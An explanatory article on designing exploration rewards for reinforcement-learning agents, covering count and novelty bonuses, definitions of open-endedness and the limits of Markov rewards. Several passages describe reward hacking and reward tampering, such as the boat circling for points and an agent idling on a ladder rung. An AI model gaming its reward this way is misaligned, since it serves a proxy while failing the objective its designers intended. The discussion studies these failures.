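# Specifying exploration as a reward for open-ended agents

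## What it means to reward exploration

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. An agent that only repeats what has earned reward so far will miss anything better that it has not yet tried, so it also has to explore. Designers can make some of the agent's actions random, or they can add a second reward for exploring, which the agent earns by, for instance, reaching places it has rarely seen or encountering things it failed to predict.

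Every exploration reward is a formula that stands in for something the designer cannot specify exactly. Agents have earned such rewards without learning anything useful. Judging a reward therefore means asking whether it encourages the exploration the designer intended and whether that exploration lasts.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

At each step t, the environment is in a state s_t and the agent picks an action a_t. The environment then moves to a new state s_{t+1}, and the agent receives a numerical reward r_t. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called its policy, written π. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network that turns what the agent observes into a probability for each action. The reward function, R, is the rule that determines r_t. In the standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, R depends only on the current state, the action and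 the next state. A reward of this form is called a Markov reward, and it does not depend on how the agent reached the current state.

Training aims at the total over time, which researchers call the return:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey of the field, γ is 0.99. A reward of 1 is then worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the shorter route is better. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and the task gives the agent no reason to explore, because any benefit from what it learns would come later. J_R(π) is the average return of a policy π under a reward function R, and training searches for a policy that maximizes it.

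Many experiments on exploration do this with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). By the time of *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024), it had become one of the most popular algorithms of its type. PPO runs the current policy to collect a batch of experience, then makes several passes over that batch, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowering that of the others. To keep one batch from changing the policy too much, it removes the incentive to move an action's probability beyond a narrow band around its old value. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the method averaged 0.82 with a band of 20 per cent either way and −0.39 without a band. PPO can also include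 an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out. This makes the agent's behaviour more varied, whether or not it has seen the results of those actions before.

### Sparse rewards and the exploration bonus

Varied behaviour is often not enough, as the small test worlds in MiniGrid show. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes MiniGrid, a library of flat worlds made of square tiles. Each tile is empty or holds an object such as a wall, a key or a goal. The agent typically sees only nearby tiles and has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens doors) and done. By default, it receives no reward until it completes its mission.

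In the DoorKey task, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door with it and walk to a green square. The grids range from 5×5 to 16×16 tiles. According to the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, the task's documentation page, the reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) for success and 0 for failure. An agent that finishes in half the allowed steps earns 0.55, and one that finishes on the last step earns 0.1. Until the agent completes all three steps in order within a single episode (one run from start to finish), every policy it tries earns zero, so the reward gives training no basis for preferring one policy over another. Researchers call such a reward sparse, and the Farama Foundation says classical algorithms struggle with DoorKey because of this sparseness.

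The cheapest remedy is the ε-greedy rule: take the action that looks best most of the time, and a random one with a small probability ε. Murphy notes that this can lead to dithering, in which the agent keeps changing course. A more directed remedy is to pay for exploring at every step:

total reward = task reward + β × exploration bonus

The task reward, which many papers call the extrinsic reward, is for the outcome the designer wants. The exploration bonus, or intrinsic reward, comes from the agent's own experience. The coefficient β sets how much the bonus counts relative to the task reward. One simple bonus is 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, so the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 1/2 on the fourth and 1/10 on the hundredth. In DoorKey, this rewards the agent for crossing the room, holding the key (which puts it in a new state) and stepping through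 the door, well before it reaches the goal.

In the same example, the bonus can draw the agent away from the goal. With β at 1, two first visits are worth more than the goal, and reaching the goal ends the episode. The bonus for a given state also shrinks with each visit, so it depends on the agent's history and is not Markov with respect to the state alone.

### Proxy rewards and how they fail

A proxy reward is a reward function that stands in for an objective nobody can write down exactly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes how one failed in CoastRunners, a video game in which players race boats around a course. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, but not for progress around it. The researchers assumed that an agent trained to score points would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated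 lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to meet them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

The intended objective here was to finish quickly and ahead of the others, and the proxy reward was the points. The mismatch between the two is reward misspecification, and it existed before the agent took its first action. What the agent then learned to do is reward hacking: raising the proxy reward while doing worse by the intended objective. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) has a compact version of this. Let R be the reward used in training and R* the intended one. A change of policy from π to π′ induces reward hacking if

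J_R(π′) > J_R(π) and J_{R*}(π′) < J_{R*}(π).

A boat that gives up racing for circling fits the definition, since its points rise as its chance of finishing falls. (The formal theory starts with Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, for whom hackability is a property of a pair of reward functions.)

Reward tampering is a different failure, in which the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward or with its inputs. The boat hit real targets and the game counted them correctly, so it did not tamper with its reward. A tampering agent would have overwritten the score in the computer's memory. Designers commonly assume that an agent's actions cannot affect its reward function. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *Specification gaming* that this assumption holds in a sealed simulator but fails in the real world, where every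 reward function exists on a physical machine or in somebody's head.

They also don't fault the learning algorithm in cases like the boat's, because it did its job. A stronger algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would have missed, so a correct specification matters more as algorithms improve. They read the targets as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for intermediate steps that should help the agent towards the final outcome, although the points were part of the game and the researchers didn't add them. An exploration bonus also rewards intermediate steps, and an agent may get more reward from those steps than from reaching the final outcome.

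### Three things that "explore" can mean

Anyone who watches the boat can tell that it is not racing. Exploration has no comparable check, because the word covers at least three aims. A designer may want the agent to search for a task reward, in which case exploring has no further purpose once the agent finds it. The designer may instead want the agent to learn how its environment works, with or without a task, or may want a system that never stops producing new things.

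Suppose a robot stands in a room with ten closed drawers, a panel of eight switches and a chute that supplies unlimited toy bricks. One drawer holds a coin, and the robot gets a task reward of 1 for handing it over. Nobody has listed what the other drawers hold. Each switch controls one fixed lamp, but the robot does not know which. It already knows how bricks behave.

If the aim is to search for the task reward, the robot should open drawers until it sees the coin, hand it over and stop. If the coin is in the third drawer, the robot leaves the other seven shut and the switches untouched. If the aim is to find out how the room works, the robot should open all ten drawers and flip each switch once. After those eighteen actions it has nothing left to discover, and it never needs to hand over the coin or touch a brick. If the aim is to produce new things endlessly, the robot should go to the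 chute and build, and it may never touch the drawers or switches.

For the first few minutes these aims can look alike, since opening a drawer serves both the search for the coin and the survey of the room. A designer therefore cannot tell from a short trial which of the two a bonus rewards. The bricks are a bigger problem, because a bonus for unfamiliar sights will eventually be highest at the chute, where there is always another arrangement to look at. The agent will then build towers even if the designer wanted a wiring diagram. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) bases its account on this difference between varied observations and evidence about the world. It treats exploration as what an agent learns about its world through interaction, including what it learns about actions it never takes.

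### Open-endedness

Specifying a process that produces new things without end requires a definition of "new". More than 200 machine-learning papers used the term "open-ended learning" in 2022, but very few defined it, according to *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023). Earlier attempts at a definition combined several properties, such as autonomy and abstraction, while Sigaud and colleagues use only one. In their definition, an observer considers a process open-ended if, for any time t, there is a later time t′ at which the process generates something new from that observer's perspective. The number of distinct products therefore has no upper limit.

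The condition is deliberately weak. Sigaud and colleagues concede that an agent whose goal is to count to ever larger numbers meets it if the observer is undemanding. To strengthen the condition, they suggest that observers could insist on products that are "interestingly new", or that the process could be required to invent new kinds of goal as well as new goals.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) describe the observer's role in more detail in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. A system produces a sequence of artefacts, which may be designs, papers or successive versions of a policy. The observer studies the first t artefacts and uses what it has learned to predict a later one, the T-th. The error of that prediction is ℓ(t, T), and E denotes the average over any randomness. A system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions.

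- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. From any fixed history, there is always a less predictable artefact further ahead.
- **Learnability:** for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. A longer history makes any given later artefact easier to predict.

Novelty and learnability both depend on the observer. Suppose the brick-building robot makes a tower one brick taller each day. An observer who has watched until day t and expects the height to stay the same will be wrong by T − t bricks about day T. That error grows with T and shrinks with t, so the tower is open-ended for this observer. An observer who has spotted the rule makes no errors from the second day on, so for them the tower meets neither condition. Under Sigaud and colleagues' definition, the tower qualifies as long as the observer counts each new height as new. Learnability,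 together with novelty, also excludes the noisy TV, a source of endless random observations.

Hughes and colleagues use a system that designs aircraft to illustrate how novelty and learnability depend on the observer. A mouse may find the designs novel but cannot learn from them. A student of aerospace engineering finds them both novel and learnable. An alien with vast knowledge of the subject understands them all and finds nothing new. Their definition leaves what counts as interesting to the choice of error measure, which determines the features on which the observer scores its predictions. A designer who adopts the definition still has to decide what is worth predicting, and that decision is as open to misspecification as any reward.

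Any system that people can watch to the end also fails the requirement that novelty never run out, so Hughes and colleagues allow a finite version with a time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. They put its horizon at about a month of training, after which novelty began to level off. They attribute this to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's network.

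Open-endedness does not imply thoroughness either. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as open-ended for human experts because they could learn from its play but still met new strategies that beat them. Other researchers later found strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn that beat reimplementations of its successor, AlphaZero. Years of novel and learnable play had not removed this weakness, so a designer who wants an agent to find out how its environment works cannot count on open-endedness to make it do so.

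So far, the observer has only watched the system from outside. Hughes and colleagues call it a proxy observer when its judgments feed back into training. If an exploration bonus comes from the agent's own prediction errors, the agent's predictor is the proxy observer, and the agent can raise its reward by choosing what data the predictor receives.

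## Whether a reward function can express exploration

A designer who rewards an agent for exploring assumes that a reward can describe exploration. Researchers in reinforcement learning commonly assume this of every goal. Richard Sutton stated the assumption as the reward hypothesis, which holds that whatever people mean by a goal can be treated as maximizing the expected total of a single numerical signal. Exploration is a hard case for the hypothesis because the worth of opening a drawer depends on whether the agent has opened it before.

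### What the reward hypothesis presupposes

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions under which the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. Because chance affects what happens, the ranking also has to cover lotteries, which yield different histories with given probabilities. Four of their conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

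- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the goal ranks one higher or counts them as equal.
- Transitivity: if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.
- Independence: mixing both A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which ranks higher.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

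A ranking meets these four conditions exactly when there is a utility function u that gives every history a number, such that lotteries rank by their average u. That is enough for a reward of some kind, since the designer can pay the agent at each step the amount by which the step raised u. Such a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, however, and a Markov reward may not. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step and let A and B be two ways of continuing after it. Placing t in front of both must multiply the difference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, which depends only on t:

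u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

A goal has a Markov reward, with a discount factor that can vary from step to step, if and only if it meets all five conditions. The proof is also written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

Surveying a room breaks the fifth condition. Suppose the drawers in the robot's room swing shut by themselves, so the robot's observations don't show which ones it has opened. Let A be "open drawer 1" and B be "open drawer 2". At the outset the designer has no preference between them, so u(A) − u(B) is 0. Let t also be "open drawer 1". The designer prefers t·B, in which the robot opens two different drawers, to t·A, in which it opens the same drawer twice. But the condition requires u(t·A) − u(t·B) to be γ(t) × 0, which is 0. Therefore, no Markov reward on these observations can capture the designer's preference.

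Completeness can fail too. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that it rules out goals with values that nobody can compare, and give happiness and justice as a possible example. A designer who wants the robot both to understand the room and to build new things, but has no view on how much of one is worth how much of the other, does not yet have a goal that a reward can express.

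### Policies that a Markov reward cannot single out

The same limit appears when a designer starts from behaviour by naming a set of acceptable policies. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that for some sets, no Markov reward gives all the acceptable policies the same return and every other policy a lower one.

Their main example has two states, left and right, and two actions, 1 and 2. In the simplest version, the agent alternates between the states whatever it does. Policy "12" takes action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right. The agent collects a discounted total of x₁ on the left if it always takes action 1 there, and x₂ if it always takes action 2. The corresponding totals on the right are y₁ and y₂, so policy 12 has a return of x₁ + y₂.

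Suppose the designer accepts policies 11, 12 and 21, and rejects only 22. If all acceptable policies must earn the same return, comparing 11 with 12 gives y₁ = y₂, and comparing 11 with 21 gives x₁ = x₂. Then x₂ + y₂ = x₁ + y₁, so the rejected policy is optimal too. If the designer allows unequal returns, a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 puts all three acceptable policies above 22. But 11 then earns the most, so an agent trained to the optimum will never take action 2.

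Tolerance does not help either if the designer accepts only 12 and 21. This is a small exploration task in which the agent should try both actions, no matter which one it tries in which state. The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to x₁ + x₂ + y₁ + y₂, and so do those of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies cannot both beat the unacceptable ones. Whether action 2 is right in one state depends on what the agent does in the other, and a Markov reward cannot express that dependence. "Always move in the same direction" on a grid fails for a similar reason.

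Such cases are common in small environments. Abel, Dabney and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, typically in environments with four states and three actions, and found that in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward. Sets of less similar policies were less likely to have one. Their efficient algorithm finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists, but the designer must supply an exact description of the environment. Even when a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. Both limitations are awkward for exploration, which matters most when the environment is unknown.

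These results depend on what the state includes. Bowling and colleagues note that the two-action task violates their fifth condition and that a richer state description can fix this. If the state records the agent's last action, a designer can reward the agent for taking the other one. The results also don't rule out writing a reward for behaviour the designer can already specify exactly. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a Markov reward can make any single policy optimal, provided the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

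A stricter test is whether the reward ranks all policies correctly, which matters because training in a complex environment rarely reaches the best one. When a designer has several rewards to balance, a single Markov reward passes this test only if the intended trade-off is a weighted sum of them. It cannot in general express the goal of maximizing the smaller of two totals, such as the time spent in the less visited of two rooms. It also fails the test for most requirements about what the agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start", which is a natural rule for an explorer.

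### Even coverage of two rooms

Consider an agent that divides its time between rooms A and B. If p is the share of time it spends in A, and each room pays a fixed reward, its average reward per step is

p × r_A + (1 − p) × r_B

This is linear in p, so unless the two rewards are equal, it is highest when the agent spends all its time in one room. If they are equal, every split is equally good. The entropy of the visits, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), has a single peak, at an even split.

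| Share of time in A | Average reward, rooms pay 0.5 and 0.5 | Average reward, rooms pay 0.6 and 0.4 | Entropy of visits (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy et al., 2021) gives the general version. Under a fixed reward, return is a weighted sum of the shares of time the agent spends on each state-action pair, so some deterministic policy is always optimal. But when the aim is to maximize the entropy of those shares, every optimal policy in some environments has to randomize, so no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies.

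A designer could still get an even split between the rooms by rewarding each crossing of the doorway. The agent would then step back and forth through the doorway and never reach the far corners of either room.

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, maximize the entropy of state visits by changing the reward as they go. Their algorithm keeps a growing collection of policies, each with a weight, and repeats four steps:

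1. Estimate how often the weighted collection visits each state.
2. Set each state's reward to the slope of the entropy at those visits, which is high for rarely visited states.
3. Find a policy that does well under this reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.
4. Add that policy to the collection and scale down the weights of the others.

Suppose the first policy stays in room A. An unvisited room would have an infinite slope, so the algorithm adds a small constant to the shares. With a constant of 0.01, the reward is 4.6 for room B and −1.0 for room A, so the next policy goes to B. If each new policy gets a weight of 0.1, the share of A falls to 0.9, then 0.81, and after seven rounds to 0.48. Room A now has the smaller share and the higher reward, so the next policy returns to it, and the shares then hover around one half.

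Hazan and colleagues proved that the collection gets as close to the maximum entropy as the designer likes, given a good enough planner for step 3 and good enough estimates for step 1. For smooth objectives, the number of rounds does not depend on the number of states. Entropy is smooth only with the added constant, but their bound on the rounds then grows with the number of states.

High entropy does not guarantee that the agent learns anything. Viteri and colleagues constructed a three-state example in which every entropy-maximizing policy settles in a random state where the agent learns nothing about the environment.

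### A single run needs memory

To use the finished collection, the agent draws one policy at the start of a run and follows it throughout. In the two-room example, each policy in the collection stays in a single room, so no run covers both. Visits are split evenly between the rooms only on average over many runs.

Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, therefore replace the entropy of the average visits with the average entropy of the visits within one run. In their illustration, an agent starts midway between two rooms with just enough steps to tour each of them once. Each time it stands in the middle, a policy that depends only on the agent's position can do no better than toss a coin. Half of its runs then cover both rooms, a quarter tour the left room twice and a quarter the right room twice. If only the rooms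 count, the average entropy within a run is 0.5 bits. An agent that remembers which room it has toured gets 1 bit every time. (A clock would serve as well here, but not where chance affects how the run unfolds.)

Mutti and colleagues proved that there is always a deterministic policy with full memory of the run that achieves the best possible score. Policies without memory fall short whenever the best of them has to randomize. But finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. To illustrate the difficulty, three states and nine steps allow up to 3⁹, or 19,683, possible histories, and each further step triples that maximum.

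Suggested compromises include remembering only the last few steps, keeping a fading record of recent visits, or using a recurrent neural network, which carries forward a summary of the past. The memory needed depends on the environment. In a three-state version of the two rooms, a two-step window loses nothing, but another small test world requires memory of the whole run to avoid any loss.

### Exploring without a reward for it

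A rival view is that exploration needs no reward of its own. An agent that maximizes task reward and takes its own uncertainty into account already has a reason to explore, because what it learns may help it get more reward. The Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, whose origins go back to the late 1950s, formalizes this idea. The agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment it might be in. The state combines the physical state s with the history h of everything the agent has observed. Since h determines what the agent should now believe, the agent's knowledge is part of the state. A policy for this larger process is a complete learning algorithm, and the best policy explores exactly as far as exploring raises the expected task return.

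Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, illustrate this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating earns 21 per step. With probability 0.1 a nearby bush has food worth 150 per step, and otherwise it has none. Moving between the plants costs 5, and the discount factor is 0.95. Staying on the weed for ever is worth

21 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 420.

The alternative is to move to the bush and take a bite. If there is food, the caterpillar stays, which is worth 150 ÷ 0.05 = 3,000 from that point on. If there is none, it has wasted a step, pays 5 to go back and then eats weed for good, which is worth 374.3. Exploring is therefore worth

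−5 + 0.95 × (0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × 374.3) ≈ 600.

The caterpillar should explore, even though its reward includes nothing for exploring. Exploring helps because the caterpillar can act on what it learns. A caterpillar that plans as if it would never learn anything compares 420 for staying on the weed with 280 for moving permanently to the bush, so it never leaves.

Lidayan and colleagues define the value of information in a history h as V\*(s, h) − V\*(s, h₀), where V\*(s, h) is the best expected return from state s given history h, and h₀ is the initial history. Watching a noisy TV has no value under this definition if the images cannot help the agent get more reward. Finding that a stretch of a maze is empty has value because it leaves less to search.

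The result depends heavily on the discount factor and prior the designer chooses. With a discount factor of 0.8, staying is worth 105 and exploring 100.5, so the caterpillar stays. With the factor back at 0.95 but a prior of 1 per cent for food in the bush, exploring is worth about 376, and the caterpillar again stays. If the bush is full, the caterpillar never finds out, yet it has acted optimally given its prior. A designer who relies on this approach has moved part of the specification problem from the reward to the prior.

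The approach also suits only one of the three aims that "explore" can cover, the search for a task reward. A designer who wants the agent to survey the room or keep finding new things indefinitely has to include that aim in the task reward, and so still has to work out how to express it.

Even for a search, exact planning over all histories is out of reach in all but small problems, and the learning algorithms in common use do not take the value of information into account. On Lidayan and colleagues' account, exploration bonuses help because they make up for this. A bonus for unfamiliar states or failed predictions is a rough estimate of how much the agent's new information is worth, and it misleads the agent wherever the estimate is poor. (They also prove that certain bonuses, paid as changes in a score, leave the best learning algorithm unchanged.)

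### Paying for a means as if it were an end

If information is valuable because of what the agent can do with it, a bonus for information pays for a means. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly this can go. They distinguish the reward of a state, which is what being there is worth in itself, from its value, which includes the rewards it leads to. A proxy reward conflates the two if, up to shifting and scaling, it equals

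(1 − β) × reward + β × value

for some β above 0.

Their example has three states: a common state with reward 0, a stepping stone with reward −1 and a goal with a large reward. From the stepping stone the agent can stay or move on to the goal, and the goal leads back to the common state. Suppose the goal's reward is 20 and an attempt to get from the common state to the stepping stone succeeds one time in a hundred. The best policy is to keep cycling through the three states. Each cycle takes 102 steps on average and gives a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step.

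Now let β be 0.1. The stepping stone's value is about 18.6 higher than the common state's, so its proxy reward is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.6, or 0.96. An agent that stays there collects 0.96 per step, compared with about 0.21 for going round. It therefore stays, earning a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues proved that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, has this effect once the goal's reward is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

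They name two features that make an environment prone to this failure: highly rewarding states that the agent cannot visit often, and unrewarding but promising states that it can visit as often as it likes. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they did not study exploration bonuses. Still, exploration often has both features. An agent can make a discovery only once, but it can keep returning to the state that led to it, and a bonus that keeps rewarding that state gives the agent a reason to stay there.

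Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe an agent that other researchers had trained to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge using a reward learned from human feedback. The agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward rewarded reaching the top rung because good things usually followed, so the agent stayed there indefinitely. Learned rewards are especially prone to this problem because people choose between options partly by where they lead. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people compare single steps in this way, a standard method for learning rewards recovers the value of each state and presents it as the reward.

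### What history-dependent bonuses cost

A bonus that fades as the agent explores does not keep rewarding it for the same doorway forever. It also avoids the limits on Markov rewards, since it can reward the agent for a drawer the first time and not the second. However, the reward changes while the agent is learning from it. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) describes two consequences for algorithms that learn by estimating future reward. They need more data because the reward they are estimating keeps changing, and their estimates continue to include bonuses that the agent can no longer receive.

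The second effect is easy to reproduce with the visit-count bonus 1/√N. Suppose an agent's estimate starts at the first bonus, 1, and moves a tenth of the way towards each new one. After ten visits the estimate is 0.64, although the bonus on the tenth visit was only 0.32, so the agent keeps returning to a place that is no longer very novel.

One remedy is to put the relevant part of the history into the state. For ten drawers, a record of which ones the robot has opened has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible values. Once the robot can see that record, a reward of 1 for opening a new drawer is an ordinary Markov reward. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer and Romoff, 2023) applies this idea to bonuses such as those based on visit counts and state-visitation entropy, giving the agent's neural network an encoded summary of the statistics used to compute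 the bonus. This improved results across several kinds of environment, including sparse-reward tasks and three-dimensional navigation. The enlarged state makes the bonus predictable, but the bonus can still conflict with the task. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that adding a bonus changes the decision problem, and that a bonus that persists may leave the trained policy suboptimal for the original task.

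## Rewards for rarely seen situations

The simplest reward for rarity is the visit-count bonus, 1/√N, which falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. The square root comes from statistics. When an agent estimates an outcome's probability from N tries, its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving the error takes four times as many tries. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) describe an earlier algorithm that adds β/√N to the estimated reward of each action and guarantees a limit on how far the agent falls short of the best policy. They also cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that a bonus of at most β/N cannot provide this guarantee.

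The bonus also favours spreading visits across states. A hundred visits to one state earn 18.6 in total, while 25 visits to each of four states earn 34.6. The total can grow without limit, but the average bonus per step falls towards zero. Viteri and colleagues proved this for a version of the bonus in a small world with four possible observations, where it holds under every policy, including those that inspect the world thoroughly.

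### When states hardly ever repeat

Counting works well in a MiniGrid room, where the agent keeps returning to the same few states. In an Atari game, the agent sees a picture of the screen, and the picture changes if an enemy moves by even one pixel. Almost every count is then zero, so the bonus is the same everywhere and doesn't guide the agent.

Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They used a density model, a program that gives each picture a probability based on the pictures the agent has seen so far. An unfamiliar picture that resembles familiar ones gets a fairly high probability too. The calculation has three steps:

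1. Record the probability ρ that the model gives to the current picture.
2. Train the model on that picture once and record the new probability, ρ′.
3. Find the count N̂ and the total n̂ for which an ordinary tally would have changed in the same way, so that N̂/n̂ = ρ and (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1) = ρ′.

The solution is

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) ÷ (ρ′ − ρ).

Suppose the model gives a picture a probability ρ of 0.01. If one more look raises the probability to 0.02, the pseudo-count is 0.98, as if the agent had seen the picture about once. If the probability rises only to 0.011, the pseudo-count is about 9.9, because a picture that changes the model less counts as more familiar.

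In a test on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, the chicken reached the far side 1,285 times, with the cars in different positions. The pseudo-count for crossing was almost zero at first and then grew roughly in proportion to the real number of crossings, although it remained a fraction of it.

According to *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), the density model must learn more slowly as time goes on. Otherwise, seeing an old picture again would keep shifting its probability, and the picture would go on seeming new. A cruder method, which the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits to Tang and colleagues, converts each state into a short code and counts how often each code occurs.

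Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, computed an exploration bonus without a density model. Their method, RND, uses two neural networks. The target network has fixed random weights and turns each picture into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The predictor network learns to reproduce those numbers from the pictures the agent sees. The bonus is the predictor's squared error, which is large for unfamiliar pictures because neural networks make smaller errors on inputs like those they trained on.

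To check this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with a varying number of images of another digit. The more examples of the other digit it had trained on, the smaller its error on new images of that digit.

### Novelty that restarts each episode

With a lifetime count, a door earns the agent only 0.01 after 10,000 passages, yet the agent has to go through it in every episode to reach whatever lies beyond. In *Never Give Up*, Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) therefore gave their agent a memory that they emptied at the start of each episode. The bonus is high when the current situation differs from the most similar ones in that memory. They multiply it by a factor between 1 and 5, based on RND, which is larger for situations that have been rare throughout training. Emptying the memory restores the bonus, so the agent has a reason to explore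 its surroundings again in every episode.

### What the bonuses achieved on Atari games

Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test. Its first level has 24 rooms full of traps, and hundreds of steps can separate one reward from the next. Most earlier agents averaged close to zero. With pseudo-counts, Bellemare and colleagues' agent learned to get through 15 rooms consistently within 50 million training frames, and one run reached 6,600 points.

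Burda and colleagues' best agent often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level. Most of their runs lasted 1.97 billion frames. Agents rewarded only with the RND bonus, not game points, still found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21.

Part of this success came from how Burda and colleagues treated the end of a game. Setting the agent's expected bonus to zero at "game over" would discourage it from risking a jump towards an unexplored room, so they included bonuses from later games in the total of future bonuses. They still ended the total of task rewards at "game over", because otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this endlessly.

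The gains did not carry over well to other games. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2020), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested several bonuses, including pseudo-counts and RND, with the same learning algorithm. The bonuses raised scores on Montezuma's Revenge. On the wider set of hard-to-explore games, they gave no meaningful gain over the ε-greedy rule, which takes an occasional random action. On easy games, the bonuses that had done best on Montezuma's Revenge often did worse than ε-greedy. Training on the hard games for a billion frames instead of 200 million did not help either. Taïga and colleagues concluded that much of the apparent progress may have come from changes to the rest of the agent, and that good results on one game had hidden this.

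Never Give Up did better across games. It averaged 8,400 points on Pitfall!, where no agent had scored above zero without human demonstrations or hand-made features. In 2020, its successor, Agent57, passed the usual human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. Agent57 also learned when to explore and how far ahead to plan, so the bonus accounts for only part of this result.

Researchers are still working on the bonuses themselves. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), for example, draws the target's output from a normal distribution to make RND's bonus more consistent. But many recent experiments are on language models. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists attempts to reward these models for rare answers, high RND error, and unusual meanings or internal states.

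### Where rarity misleads

Each of these bonuses depends on a decision about which situations count as the same. If the screen shows a running clock, an agent that counts exact pictures can stand still for 100 steps and collect a bonus of 1 at each step, for a total of 100. If the designer leaves the clock out of the comparison, standing still earns 18.6. A density model reduces the problem because the clock covers few pixels, but something important, such as a key in the agent's inventory, may cover just as few. Never Give Up compares features that help to predict which action the agent took, so it tends to ignore things the agent cannot influence. That would be the wrong choice for a designer who wants the agent to study something it cannot influence, such as the weather.

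The bonus also fades at a rate that has little to do with how much the robot understands. If a drawer opens once in a thousand pulls and every failed pull looks the same, the bonus has fallen to 0.03 by about the time the robot could expect the drawer to open. With the eight switches, the bonus lasts too long. Eight flips reveal the wiring, but the lamps can form 256 patterns, and each pattern earns the full bonus when the robot first sees it. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* notes that one can interpret count bonuses as the information gained by a density model of observations. Such a model learns how common each observation is, which it can do without learning what causes what.

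*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) points out that RND's predictor eventually adapts so well that the bonus disappears. If the predictor has already learned to match the target on places the agent has never visited, the agent gets no bonus for going there.

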